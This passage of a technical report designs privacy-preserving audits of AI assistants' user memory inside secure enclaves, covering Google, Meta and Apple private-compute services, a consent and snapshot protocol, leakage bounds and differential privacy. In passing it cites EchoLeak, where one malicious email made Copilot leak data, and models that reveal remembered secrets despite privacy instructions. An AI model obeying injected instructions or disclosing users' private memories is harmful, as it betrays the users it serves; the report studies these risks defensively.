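Singapore's 2026 consensus on AI safety research puts more emphasis on this sort of engineering. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI companies and government institutes. It identifies a gap between the audit infrastructure that is possible and what has been deployed. It also lists two open challenges. The first is designing the systems, building them and integrating them into existing ones, and the second is deciding how much access each kind of evaluation needs.

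They published this in July 2026, a month before Google announced its trial. The trial partly closes the gap. A large developer has now put proprietary weights into an enclave with someone else's secret questions, but the model was small and no one inspected the hidden code. Trask and colleagues say their next goals are to use clusters of many machines and to find ways to hide a model's architecture from the auditor.

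In the long run, they want a standard process that needs almost no human effort, and they too use the browser padlock as their model. The padlock shows that a visitor's connection to a website is encrypted, but a fraudulent website can have one too. Similarly, a symbol for audits could confirm that an enclave is running approved software, but somebody would still have to decide whether to approve that software. The 28 problems that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's enclave service suggest that this decision deserves time.

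Reusing work would be a safer way to save effort. If the developer and the auditor spend several weeks agreeing on a contract and reviewing the software for the first user's 400 conversations, they could keep the contract, the code and the list of approved hashes for a second user. They would mainly need a new copy of a memory and the new person's consent, and would have to repeat the review only for software that had changed. The first audit would take just as much work, but a study of 50 users might not take much more negotiation than a study of one.

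### Tests on patient data

Of these projects, a medical one comes closest to a test with personal data. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that Google Cloud and MLCommons have brought MedPerf to Google's confidential computing service. MLCommons created MedPerf, an open-source platform, so that institutions could assess medical AI consistently. The new version runs models on real clinical data and is meant to keep both the data and the model's code private.

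MedPerf originally protected privacy by having each hospital run the model on its own computers, so patient records never left the institution. This protects patients well, but the developer has to give the model to every participating hospital, and a developer with valuable weights may refuse. An enclave gives both sides a neutral place to run the test. Trask and colleagues mention an earlier project, related to brain tumour research, in which MedPerf evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, the same service that hosted the Gemini trial.

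These projects show that hospitals and developers are willing to consider enclaves for sensitive records, but a medical test is simpler because the patient's scan is itself the test question. The scoring program compares the model's answer with what doctors already know about the scan. The personal data and the test data therefore come from the same owner, and the enclave has to keep only two owners' secrets apart.

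In the 400 conversations, the auditor owns the questions and the user owns the memory, so the enclave must protect a third owner's secrets. Consent also works differently. A hospital can apply one set of rules to thousands of records and has staff to check how others will use those records, whereas an assistant's user would have to decide alone or find someone to check.

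## Private AI services in use, and what adding a user's memory would require

Google, Meta and Apple each already run a service in which a phone sends personal data to a server, where a large model owned by the company processes it. Each service has protections meant to stop the company's own staff from reading the data. Lee and colleagues count Microsoft among the companies deploying similar systems. No published description of these services includes an auditor who tests the model on a person's data, but the services show how much of such an audit companies can already build. Google also plans to add a stored personal memory, which none of the double-blind trials included.

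### How three services handle personal data

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, first published in 2024, describes a service for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes one that runs Gemini models for features on Google's phones. Meta's Private Processing is a similar service for WhatsApp messages.

| | Google | Meta | Apple |
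|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD processors and TPUs, Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Apple's own chips and, since 2026, Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud |
| Who approves the server software | Google, using internal reference values | Meta, which logs the hashes with Cloudflare | Apple, whose devices accept only software it has signed |
| Where the server's keys come from | A Google key service gives them to servers that pass its checks | Each enclave generates its own | In Google's cloud, a separate confidential virtual machine holds them |
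| What remains after a request | Nothing once the session ends, though Google plans a stored memory | Nothing, by design | Nothing, by design |
| Outside scrutiny | Paid reviews by security firms | Paid reviews by security firms | Published software and special servers for researchers |

A phone that uses Private AI Compute connects to a front-end server in an AMD enclave. That server passes the request through a chain of other servers to the TPUs that run the model. Neighbouring servers check each other, so the phone's trust in the TPUs depends on its trust in the front end. Google describes the TPU platform as "hardened" and comparable to a typical enclave.

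The phone accepts a server that can prove it has a secret key, which Google issues to machines that match Google's own reference values. Google publishes hashes of the software in a public ledger, but in 2025 outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence that would show whether the servers were running it. Google promised to allow this inspection in a later release. If Google were also the developer under audit, it would be vouching for itself, as it did in the Gemini trial.

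Apple's newest arrangement is closer to what an audit needs, because one company owns the software and another hosts it. Apple originally ran its service only in its own data centres. In June 2026 it announced that its most demanding requests would go to Google's cloud. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says the two companies built the platform for this together.

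Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and also opens them to inspection, rather than relying on confidential virtual machines alone to keep the host out. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every machine in the fleet. The confidential virtual machine that holds the keys receives no outside input, which makes it harder for a malicious request to reach the keys.

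An auditor could borrow most of these measures but could not use the service as it stands. Apple's devices reject any software that Apple has not signed, so Apple could block the auditor's scoring code. The announcement covers users' data and does not explain how Apple protects its model weights from Google. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

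### Hiding one user among many

All three services try to hide who sent a request, because an attacker who cannot tell users apart cannot steer a chosen victim to a compromised server. Google's traffic passes through other companies' relays, which hide the phone's internet address. An anonymous token replaces the user's account, so the server can verify that the phone may use the service without identifying its owner.

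This protection has weak points. Apple uses Fastly and Cloudflare as relays, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* warns that they could identify a user if they colluded with Apple. The same article describes a flaw in Meta's service that let a malicious server give particular phones distinctive encryption keys and recognise those phones later. The security firm NCC Group found a timing clue in Google's relay that could sometimes identify a user. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

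An audit would lose most of this cover because the host would know which machine was to receive a volunteer's memory at an agreed time, and could concentrate its efforts there. The parties could restore some of the cover by testing many volunteers in random order, on machines drawn from a large pool only after everyone has signed. No existing service does this for an audit.

### What the reviewers examined

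Google paid NCC Group for a review. According to the firm's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, first on the overall architecture and then on selected components. The full report from NCC Group (2025) calls the coverage reasonable, but lists limits on how thoroughly the firm could examine several components, including the attestation between the front end and the model servers, the handling of crash reports, and the rules on what data may leave.

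NCC Group (2025) tested seven assurances that Meta had specified for WhatsApp's message summaries. It did not examine the services or key management of AMD, NVIDIA, Fastly or Cloudflare, all of which the system depends on, and it warned that the code might change before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) covers 12 weeks of work. Besides the serious attestation flaws, the firm found two ways that changing encryption keys could reveal a user's identity. It also found that sensitive data could end up in a log on the user's phone, where a server enclave could not protect it.

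These reviewers looked for security flaws and did not test how the models behave. Apple gives outsiders the most direct access, by publishing its server software and letting researchers work on live servers in a special research mode. Researchers use this access to try to break the service, not to compare an assistant's answers with and without a user's memory.

### Anthropic's design principles

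*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, gives design principles for protecting both model weights and user data in one system. It does not describe a working service. The three parties in its scheme are the model's owner, the data's owner, and the service provider that supplies the machines. The service provider has no secret of its own, and there is no auditor whose questions must be kept secret.

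Some of the principles would still apply. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the enclave contain only a general-purpose program for loading and running models. The model's weights and architecture arrive separately and encrypted, so anyone can read the program without learning how the model works. This would avoid the hidden inference code that the Gemini auditors had to accept, provided the developer could run its model well on such a program.

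The paper also distinguishes two ways of sharing the program's source code. If only the model's owner and the service provider can read it, they can each check that the program doesn't act against their interests, but the user has to trust them. If the code is open, the user can check it or ask someone else to. An audit would need open code, or at least code that both the auditor and a representative of the user could read.

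Keys need similar care. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider running the key service on the developer's own machine or inside an enclave instead. They also suggest logging every use and keeping the service offline until someone needs it, which would suit an audit that might need the key only once. It would make little sense to give the user's key to the developer's cloud account, because the same rule change would let an intruder decrypt the memory.

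### A memory that only the user's devices can unlock

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory for Private AI Compute, which until then had erased everything at the end of a task. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google is adding the memory because it considers lists of personal facts and preferences too little context for an assistant to help continuously.

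Each user will have a separate encrypted database in Google's cloud, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When a model needs the user's memory, the device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave. The enclave decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves anything new, and re-encrypts the database. Pogorelec adds that devices will be able to verify the server software before sending anything. Google has published a record of that software and the results of an independent audit. Trail of Bits lists an audit of the memory feature dated September 2026.

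TikTok's slides for a 2026 USENIX privacy conference describe a similar system, with private storage and an encryption key that the user controls.

These designs affect who can hand over the memory for an audit. OpenAI can read what ChatGPT remembers, so it could supply a copy without the user's help. With Google's design, the user's device would have to take part, so the user could stop the test by refusing. Google presented this memory as a plan, and described uses such as resuming a conversation on another device as possibilities.

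### A protocol for three secrets

The steps below combine these parts into a procedure for the 400 conversations. No published system appears to perform the steps marked "Inference", although their components exist.

| Step | What happens | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consent | The user, the developer and the auditor sign one test plan | In part: two organisations signed a plan in the 2024 trial. The user's signature is inference |
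| 2. Snapshot | The developer's system freezes the user's state, signs the copy and encrypts it | Inference, though experimenters have frozen synthetic memories |
| 3. Attestation | Each party checks the enclave's software against the plan | Yes |
| 4. Weights | The developer releases its key, and the enclave hashes the weights | Yes |
| 5. Memory | The user's device sends the enclave the key to the snapshot | In part: Google plans this for everyday requests. Using it for a test is inference |
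| 6. Questions | The auditor sends the 200 conversations | Yes, in a trial without user data |
| 7. Runs | The assistant goes through each conversation twice, on temporary copies | In part: researchers have done this outside enclaves. Doing it inside one is inference |
| 8. Results | The enclave releases only the figures in the plan | In part: Google does this for totals over many people. Doing it for one person is inference |
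| 9. Erasure | The enclave shuts down, and the user's device deletes the snapshot's key | In part: private AI services discard session data. Erasing a test snapshot is inference |

The plan has to include enough information for the user to make a real choice without revealing the questions. It could list the questions' subjects, such as medical advice and other people's private details, along with the number of runs, the figures that will leave the enclave, and the date by which everything will be deleted. It should also name anyone who will read the answers. An independent ethics reviewer could read the questions on the user's behalf, though one more person would then know them. The enclave's software would contain the hash of the signed plan, so changing the plan would also change the measurement.

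The owners send their keys in stages so that each can check what the enclave already holds. The weights come first because the user and the auditor both want to know which model will receive their data. The auditor sends the questions last, once the hashes of the weights and the snapshot match the plan.

The user's device should create a new key for the snapshot and never send the key that protects the everyday memory. Trail of Bits notes that breaking into an enclave once is usually much easier than staying inside for every session. With a separate key, a single break-in during the test would expose the snapshot but not what the user told the assistant afterwards.

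The snapshot stays read-only during the runs. Each conversation has a temporary layer that stores any new memories, which the enclave discards before the next conversation. The enclave has no connection to the user's account, so nothing from the test reaches the user's real assistant. The developer's software must also stop any background process that would normally rewrite the memory. At the end, the enclave hashes the snapshot again to confirm that it has not changed.

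Everything else should stay the same in the 200 runs without memory, including the system prompt and the safety filters. Servers often save time by caching a prompt's intermediate results for reuse, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic count cached prompts as user data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, cites LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in which data left in a shared GPU's memory let one customer reconstruct another's conversation. The enclave should therefore keep separate caches for the two sets of runs and clear the GPU afterwards.

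Google's slides for the same USENIX (2026) conference describe a working system for controlling results, in which a language model reads users' data inside an enclave and only statistics that meet set conditions for anonymity may leave. Private AI Compute also blocks all outgoing data by default, including logs and the memory dumps that programs save when they crash. An audit would need the same default, because a crash during a conversation could otherwise write both the question and the user's memory to the host's disk. However, a test of one person can't provide anonymity by combining their data with other people's, and the answers themselves can reveal personal details.

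Erasure depends on destroying keys, because nobody can prove that the host has not kept a copy of the encrypted snapshot. Once the enclave has shut down and the user's device has deleted the key, that copy should be useless. This works only if the enclave's software never saved the key or the decrypted memory anywhere else, which the parties would have to confirm by reading the code.

### Is the snapshot genuine and complete?

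A developer's signature on the snapshot proves where it came from, but not that it is complete. If the developer removed the entries most likely to lead the assistant astray before signing, every hash would still match, and memory would look safer than it is.

One way to make trimming harder is for the developer to freeze and commit to the memories of, say, 10,000 consenting people before the auditor draws 50 of them at random. The developer would have to alter the memories of all 10,000 to be sure of influencing the result. The random draw also discourages users from planting memories, since few of them would be in the test and the snapshot would be taken before they were chosen.

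Users could also check whether the memory contains particular facts. If the developer had deleted a fraction *f* of the entries at random, the chance that all *m* facts on a user's checklist survived would be (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With a tenth of the entries missing and 30 facts to check, that is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. But a dishonest developer would not delete at random, so the checklist should favour sensitive subjects such as health. A missing fact is also weak evidence, because assistants summarise and drop details in normal use, so the auditor would need to compare the number of missing facts with what is usual for that product.

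Comparing behaviour would catch a wider range of tricks. Before the test, the user could ask the everyday assistant some harmless questions whose answers depend on memory, and the enclave could put the same questions to the snapshot. If the everyday assistant accounts for the user's nut allergy when recommending a restaurant and the snapshot does not, something is missing from the snapshot. This would also expose differences in the search software, which a hash of the memory could not reveal. The auditor would have to repeat the questions and look for a consistent difference.

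Google's planned memory offers a stronger guarantee, because the snapshot could be the same encrypted database that the assistant uses every day. Google could not read the entries, so it could not selectively remove them. It could still supply last month's database, which would decrypt normally. Forough and colleagues point out that enclaves do not prevent this rollback without an extra mechanism. The user's device could provide one by storing the hash of the latest version and refusing to release the key for any other.

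Some user state may never be on the developer's servers. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected virtual machine on the phone, designed for assistants that may draw on a map of connections between a person's emails, messages and calendar. For such an assistant, the phone would have to make and sign the snapshot. The developer could not trim it, but the auditor would need evidence that the user had not tampered with it.

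### What each kind of user state adds

Short text memories are the easiest case because they take up little space, the enclave can add them directly to a prompt, and the user can read them before agreeing. The snapshot should still come from the underlying records, not the summary the user sees.

Search indexes are harder to copy exactly. Software usually finds relevant material by turning each old message into a long list of numbers and looking for the lists closest to the new question's list. These lists are meaningful only with the model that produced them, so the enclave needs that model and the same search settings. Failure rates in the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues depended heavily on the search method, so even a small change to the search could alter the audit's result. The enclave could rebuild the index from the original text and check that both versions find the same memories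 for a set of trial questions. The index should have the same protection as the text because it describes the same private material.

Personal adapter weights mix the user's secrets with the developer's. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that adjusts a model for one person. LoRA, a common method, replaces an original weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much thinner matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*. Because *BA* is a separate term, the enclave can load *W* once and leave out *BA* for the runs without memory.

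Nobody can tell what an adapter has learned about a person by reading it, and it may contain some of the user's words. The user and the developer could each encrypt it, so that the enclave would need both keys. To show that the adapter is genuine, the developer could train it in an enclave that signs a statement linking it to the base model and the user's data. Suitable hardware is arriving. Williams (2026) reports in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* that Google intends its new TPU 8tx for fine-tuning models on private data. The enclave's signature would not show that the data was harmless because, as Forough and colleagues observe, a model poisoned before measurement will still pass attestation.

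Live connections to email or files cause the most trouble because the assistant must send requests outside the enclave to use them. If the assistant searched the user's real mailbox, the email company would receive search terms that might reveal the auditor's question. New mail could arrive between the two runs and spoil the comparison. The assistant might also send a message to a real person. A mailbox can also contain hostile instructions. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

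The safest substitute would be a recording of the mailbox, which the user would download beforehand and include in the snapshot. A small program in the enclave would imitate the email service, answering searches from the recording and putting outgoing messages in a dummy outbox. The scoring program could then count attempts to send private information without anyone receiving it. This design is also an inference, and it would make the test less realistic because the recording covers only the services that someone has learned to imitate.

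### Other people in the snapshot

A user can agree to share their own private information, but their mailbox also contains other people's, such as a sister's diagnosis or a colleague's complaint about the boss. Asking all of these people for permission would be impractical, and the request itself might reveal that the user's assistant has information about them. The law on using their data without their permission differs between countries, so the parties would need legal advice before relying on the user's consent alone.

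The parties can reduce the intrusion by collecting less data. If the auditor is studying medical advice, the snapshot may have to include saved memories and past chats but not ten years of email. The plan could also bar people from reading the answers, so that no one would learn about the sister or the colleague unless the enclave failed.

Replacing names would further protect the people in the snapshot, and the auditor could measure how much this changes the assistant's behaviour. A program inside the enclave would give each person a consistent false name, and the assistant would go through the 200 conversations a third time. If the failures hardly changed across many volunteers, later audits could use the altered snapshots from the start. False names would not hide someone who can be identified from other details, such as the only surgeon in a small town.

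### Withdrawing consent

Before step 5, a user can withdraw simply by having their device delete the snapshot's key, which makes the encrypted copy unreadable. This works only if the developer made the snapshot without keeping another key to it. A developer that can read the everyday memory would also still have the original memory, so withdrawing from the test would not remove anything from the product.

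Once the enclave has the key, the user needs a way to stop a test in progress. The enclave could require a signed message from the user's device every few minutes, and wipe its memory and shut down if the messages stopped. A lost internet connection would also end the test, so a volunteer with an unreliable phone might prefer to have another trusted device send the messages. The host could sabotage the audit by blocking the messages, but it can already sabotage it by switching off the machine.

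Withdrawing from the study cannot undo the publication of its figures, and correcting them can expose the person who left. If the auditor published a total for 50 people and later a new total for 49, anyone could subtract one from the other and learn that person's result. The plan should therefore set a withdrawal deadline that falls before the enclave releases any figures. Volunteers should not see their own results before the deadline, because those with the most embarrassing results might be the most likely to leave, and the study would then understate the harm that memory does.

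## What the results of a test give away

An enclave that works perfectly can still reveal secrets, because it has to release results that depend on the private inputs. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes input privacy, meaning nobody can read the data during processing, from output privacy, meaning nobody can work backwards from the result to the data. An enclave provides input privacy but not output privacy.

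They also describe a "bundling problem", in which the information someone needs comes attached to information they don't. A barman who checks a driving licence only needs to know whether the customer is old enough, but he also sees a name and address. Similarly, an auditor who reads a transcript to see whether the medical advice was dangerous may learn about the user's illness.

Nobody has measured this kind of leak in an actual audit, so the evidence comes from mathematics and from experiments with invented users.

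### Counting the possible results

The simplest safeguard is to limit how many different results the enclave can produce. If there are *N* possible results, releasing one reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits about the secrets inside, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove this limit in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* and show that a leak of *k* bits multiplies an observer's chance of correctly guessing any secret by at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

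In the running example, the difference in failures, *b* − *c*, can be any whole number from −200 to 200, which gives 401 possible values, or just under 9 bits. An outsider with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the user's password would have at most a 401-in-a-million chance after seeing the result. This limit is much higher for more detailed results.

| What leaves the enclave | Calculation | Most it can reveal, in bits |
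|---|---|---|
| The difference *b* − *c* | log<sub>2</sub> 401 | 8.6 |
| *b* and *c* separately | log<sub>2</sub> 20,301 | 14.3 |
| A pass or fail for each of the 400 runs | 400 × 1 | 400 |
| All 400 answers, at 300 tokens each from a vocabulary of 128,000 | 400 × 300 × log<sub>2</sub> 128,000 | About 2 million |
| One layer's activations for one token (4,096 numbers of 16 bits) | 4,096 × 16 | About 65,500 |
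| The same layer's activations for every token of every answer | 120,000 × 65,536 | About 7.9 billion |

The secrets vary widely in size. The 80 people whose ChatGPT memories Dash and colleagues studied had an average of about 26 entries each. At 100 characters per entry and 8 bits per character, such a memory takes up about 21,000 bits. The 400 answers could hold almost a hundred such memories, while the difference in failures could hold about one character. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits, about four million times the limit for the answers.

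A cap on output size therefore protects the weights much better than the memory. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* recommends restricting network bandwidth to make large-scale theft difficult. A one-megabyte cap would let through only a millionth of those weights, but nearly 400 such memories.

Activations are more dangerous to the developer than these sizes suggest, because an auditor could calculate a whole weight matrix from a few thousand well-chosen measurements. Pour Demain's proposed egress pipeline is meant to limit this risk.

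### Why the limit is not an estimate

The limit holds even if the auditor's scoring script is hostile, so the user can rely on it without reading the script. A script that releases a verdict for each run could ignore the answers and use the passes and fails to spell out 50 characters of the user's memory. A script that can release only the difference could still use that number as a code, such as 17 for diabetes and 18 for depression, but it could send only one of 401 codes.

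A test run honestly usually reveals much less than the limit. Most sequences of 300 tokens are gibberish that no assistant would write, and much of a real answer depends on the question and hardly at all on the memory. Most of the 401 possible differences are also very unlikely.

Even a tiny leak can do serious harm, because a limit on the number of bits a test result reveals doesn't restrict what those bits are about. One bit is enough to reveal whether the user has HIV. An outsider can already guess a yes-or-no secret correctly at least half the time, so a guarantee that the result at most doubles this chance still allows the outsider to learn the secret with certainty.

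Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, also warns against judging a leak by its average size. One of his example programs releases the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals very little, so by the usual average measure, about seven-eighths of the information stays secret. An assistant that usually reveals little but occasionally recites everything it has stored about its user would look similarly safe by that measure.

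### Answers that reveal the memory

Some of the 200 conversations try to make the assistant disclose private details. When one succeeds, its transcript contains those details, so the user has most reason to hide the transcripts that the auditor most wants to read.

Ordinary questions can have the same effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may bring up sensitive memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *It Takes Two* (2026) used invented users and a small model to measure how such disclosures accumulate. After 48 tasks, the original model had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the users' personal attributes at least once, and one of the versions trained for comparison about 21%. A new training method kept the figure below 5%. The auditor's test has about four times as many conversations, all designed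 to make the model fail.

Checking the answers for private details before releasing them would catch only some leaks. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell from a model's routine answers whether particular facts had been in its memory. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.319, while a language model used to check the answers for leaks scored 0.058. In some cases the classifier detected a fact that the answer never mentioned.

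This experiment covered 15 facts about one invented user, so the scores could differ a lot for other people. But the team found related leaks of secret numbers in several commercial models, and concluded that output filters and privacy instructions are insufficient. Telling some models more forcefully to protect a number made the number easier to recover. An auditor therefore can't assume that transcripts are safe once a program has removed every sentence about the user.

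### Hiding one person in a panel

Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. A procedure *M* has this property, with privacy parameter *ε*, if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for any two groups *D* and *D*′ that differ in only one person's data, and any set of results *S*. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. When *ε* is 1, including one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the observer already knows.

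Suppose 1,000 users take the auditor's test, and the enclave counts those whose assistants failed more often with memory than without it. Adding or removing one user changes the count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, which is about 1.4 users when *ε* is 1. If about 300 users are affected, chance differences in who joined the panel would shift the count by about 14, so the added noise would hardly matter. A panel of 50 would still give a usable result.

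Google's system for releasing only anonymous statistics adds this kind of noise. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system's use in the Recorder app, where a language model sorts transcripts of people's recordings into topics. In their example, *ε* is set to 1. Lagzdin and Ramage say the system can also grade the app's summaries.

Google's analysts can change the model's instructions whenever they like, because the noise protects people whatever the question is. The same approach could ease the conflict in a panel audit between a user who wants to check the questions and an auditor who wants to keep them secret, because even a hostile question could reveal very little about one user through the published total.

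The guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google's system protects each upload separately, so anyone who uploads several times gets weaker protection unless the uploads are carefully scheduled. An audit should treat all 400 of a user's runs as a single unit. If it protected each run separately with an *ε* of 1, the person's overall *ε* could reach 400, which is too high to give any useful protection.

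A large panel without noise would not be enough to protect volunteers, because an attacker could fill it with fake ones. Cheu and colleagues describe a system that sets one of its own parameters to the 83rd value in a ranked list of 100. An attacker who controls the other 99 entries can place 82 low values and 17 high ones around Alice's, so that the parameter reveals her value. Google therefore adds noise when it chooses such parameters too.

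### The conflict over one person's result

The same protection makes a test of one user unreliable. If the auditor asks whether memory made one person's assistant less safe, the enclave must sometimes return the wrong answer to keep the true one private. Its answer is correct with probability at most e<sup>*ε*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>*ε*</sup>), which is about 73% when *ε* is 1.

| Privacy parameter *ε* | Chance that a yes-or-no answer about one user is right | Typical noise in a count of 1,000 users |
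|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 14 users |
| 1 | 73% | 1.4 users |
| 3 | 95% | 0.5 users |
| 5 | 99% | 0.3 users |

A formula from Issa and colleagues shows that an answer that is right 73% of the time leaks at most 0.55 bits. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) proves more generally that differential privacy limits the leak to an amount that depends on the number of people, the number of values each person's data can take, and *ε*.

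A better algorithm could not avoid this trade-off, because the auditor wants an accurate fact about one person's data, which is what differential privacy is designed to hide. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer doesn't help either, because the answers' *ε* values add up.

As a compromise, the enclave could encrypt each exact result for the user's device and give the auditor only the noisy total. Users would learn how memory affects their own assistants, but the auditor could not investigate individual cases.

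If the auditor needs one person's result, the user has to agree to reveal it. Agreeing to release *b* and *c* seems reasonable, since they can carry fewer than 15 bits. Rounding the difference to the nearest ten would leave 41 possible values, or 5.4 bits. Agreeing in advance to release 400 unread answers would be much riskier.

### Limits on repeated tests

Leaks add up over repeated tests. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that if one result leaks at most *k*<sub>1</sub> bits and another at most *k*<sub>2</sub>, the two together leak at most *k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>. This holds even if the auditor chooses the second question after seeing the first result. Ten tests that each release a difference could therefore leak up to 86 bits.

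Splitting a test into smaller ones can leak much more information. If the auditor ran each of the 200 conversations as a separate test, each would have three possible results: memory caused a failure, prevented one or made no difference. Together, the results could leak up to 317 bits, about 37 times as much as the single total.

The actual leak also depends on how well the auditor chooses its questions. Smith compares guessing a password with finding a number by asking whether it is higher or lower than each guess. Each answer reveals at most one bit in both cases, but twenty wrong passwords rule out only twenty possibilities, while twenty well-chosen comparisons can find one number among a million. An auditor could find a user's salary with such comparisons.

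The parties can agree on a fixed query budget, which limits the number of results or the total *ε*. The auditor needs this limit too, because a developer that submits successive versions of its model can gradually learn about the secret questions from the scores.

A host might try to reset the budget by restarting the enclave. In Google's system, the service that holds the decryption keys also stores the record of past use. Cheu and colleagues explain that wiping the record would destroy the keys too, and that the system can require an update to the record before a result leaves the enclave.

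A fixed budget may prevent the auditor from following up a surprising result. Suppose memory raises the failure rate by seven percentage points, and the auditor suspects that medical questions account for most of the increase. It can't check if it has already used up its budget. It could ask for a breakdown in advance, but separate differences for four subjects with 50 conversations each would raise the limit on what the results could reveal from 8.6 bits to 26.6. Under differential privacy, dividing an *ε* of 1 among ten questions would increase the noise in each panel count from 1.4 users to 14.

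### Grading inside the enclave

If a program inside the enclave grades the answers, nobody has to read them. Tandon (2026) reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production system runs a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. Tandon says speed and memory make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. Judging medical advice is much harder than sorting recordings by topic, so an audit would probably need a larger grader running on the enclave's GPU.

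The auditor would have to accept mistakes it cannot see. If the grader gave the wrong verdict in a random 5% of runs, a true difference of seven percentage points would shrink to about 6.3. This is tolerable, but a systematic error could be much worse. For example, the grader might mistake a harmless mention of the user's family for a privacy failure. If this happened in 3% of runs with memory, it would add about three points to the apparent effect of memory, because runs without memory would rarely contain such details.

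The auditor can look for these errors beforehand by testing the grader on invented users, whose transcripts people can read freely. It can also put two different graders in the enclave and release the number of runs on which they disagree, which reveals at most another 8.6 bits. A large number would be a warning of grading errors, but the auditor still couldn't see which grader was right.

### Review before release

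Someone could also review the test or its results before anything leaves the enclave. Beers and Toner describe an early example of such a review, done without an enclave, when outside researchers studied the French video platform Dailymotion. The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and the company reviewed the code before letting it run on the real data. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

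Reviewing the code in advance can prevent leaks, but it also lets a company refuse awkward questions. Beers and Toner note that in the deployments up to then, the owners could refuse any question, and they suggest legislation to make companies accept important research. Reviewing results afterwards gives the company even more power, because it could call an embarrassing result a privacy risk and block it. It would be better to agree on the format of the results beforehand and have a program check only that each number is in the permitted range.

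If the auditor insists on transcripts, the user could appoint someone to read them first. This person would know both the user's secrets and the auditor's questions. Bluemke and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem", because each new overseer is another person who could misuse the information. The appointed reader would also miss the hidden traces that Fairoze and colleagues found.

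These safeguards all make a surprising result harder to check. An auditor who receives only *b* = 18 and *c* = 4 cannot tell whether memory led to dangerous advice or confused the grader. To help the auditor investigate, the enclave could also report the subjects of the failures, within the agreed budget. The auditor could then write a fictional memory with similar features, repeat those conversations and read every answer. If the failures reappeared, the auditor could show them to the developer without exposing anyone. If they didn't, the cause might be a grading error or some detail of the real user's life, and the auditor would need the user's permission to look further.

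## Measured costs in speed and money

Running a test in an enclave makes it slower and therefore more expensive. Published measurements range from almost no delay to more than double the normal running time, mainly because software and workloads differ.

Overhead is the extra time a job takes in an enclave, as a percentage of the time it takes outside one. Many benchmarks instead report the percentage drop in throughput (tokens produced per second), which is a smaller number for the same slowdown. If throughput falls by 39%, the same test takes 64% longer, because 1/(1 − 0.39) is about 1.64.

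### Why communication costs more than arithmetic

The GPU computes on unencrypted data, so its arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that an NVIDIA B300 in confidential mode kept 99.8% of its ordinary speed on a large matrix multiplication. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took 0.12% longer in confidential mode.

The delays come from the encrypted link between the two chips. To produce one token, the processor normally sends the GPU a long series of commands, each starting a small program. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. As a rough rule,

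extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

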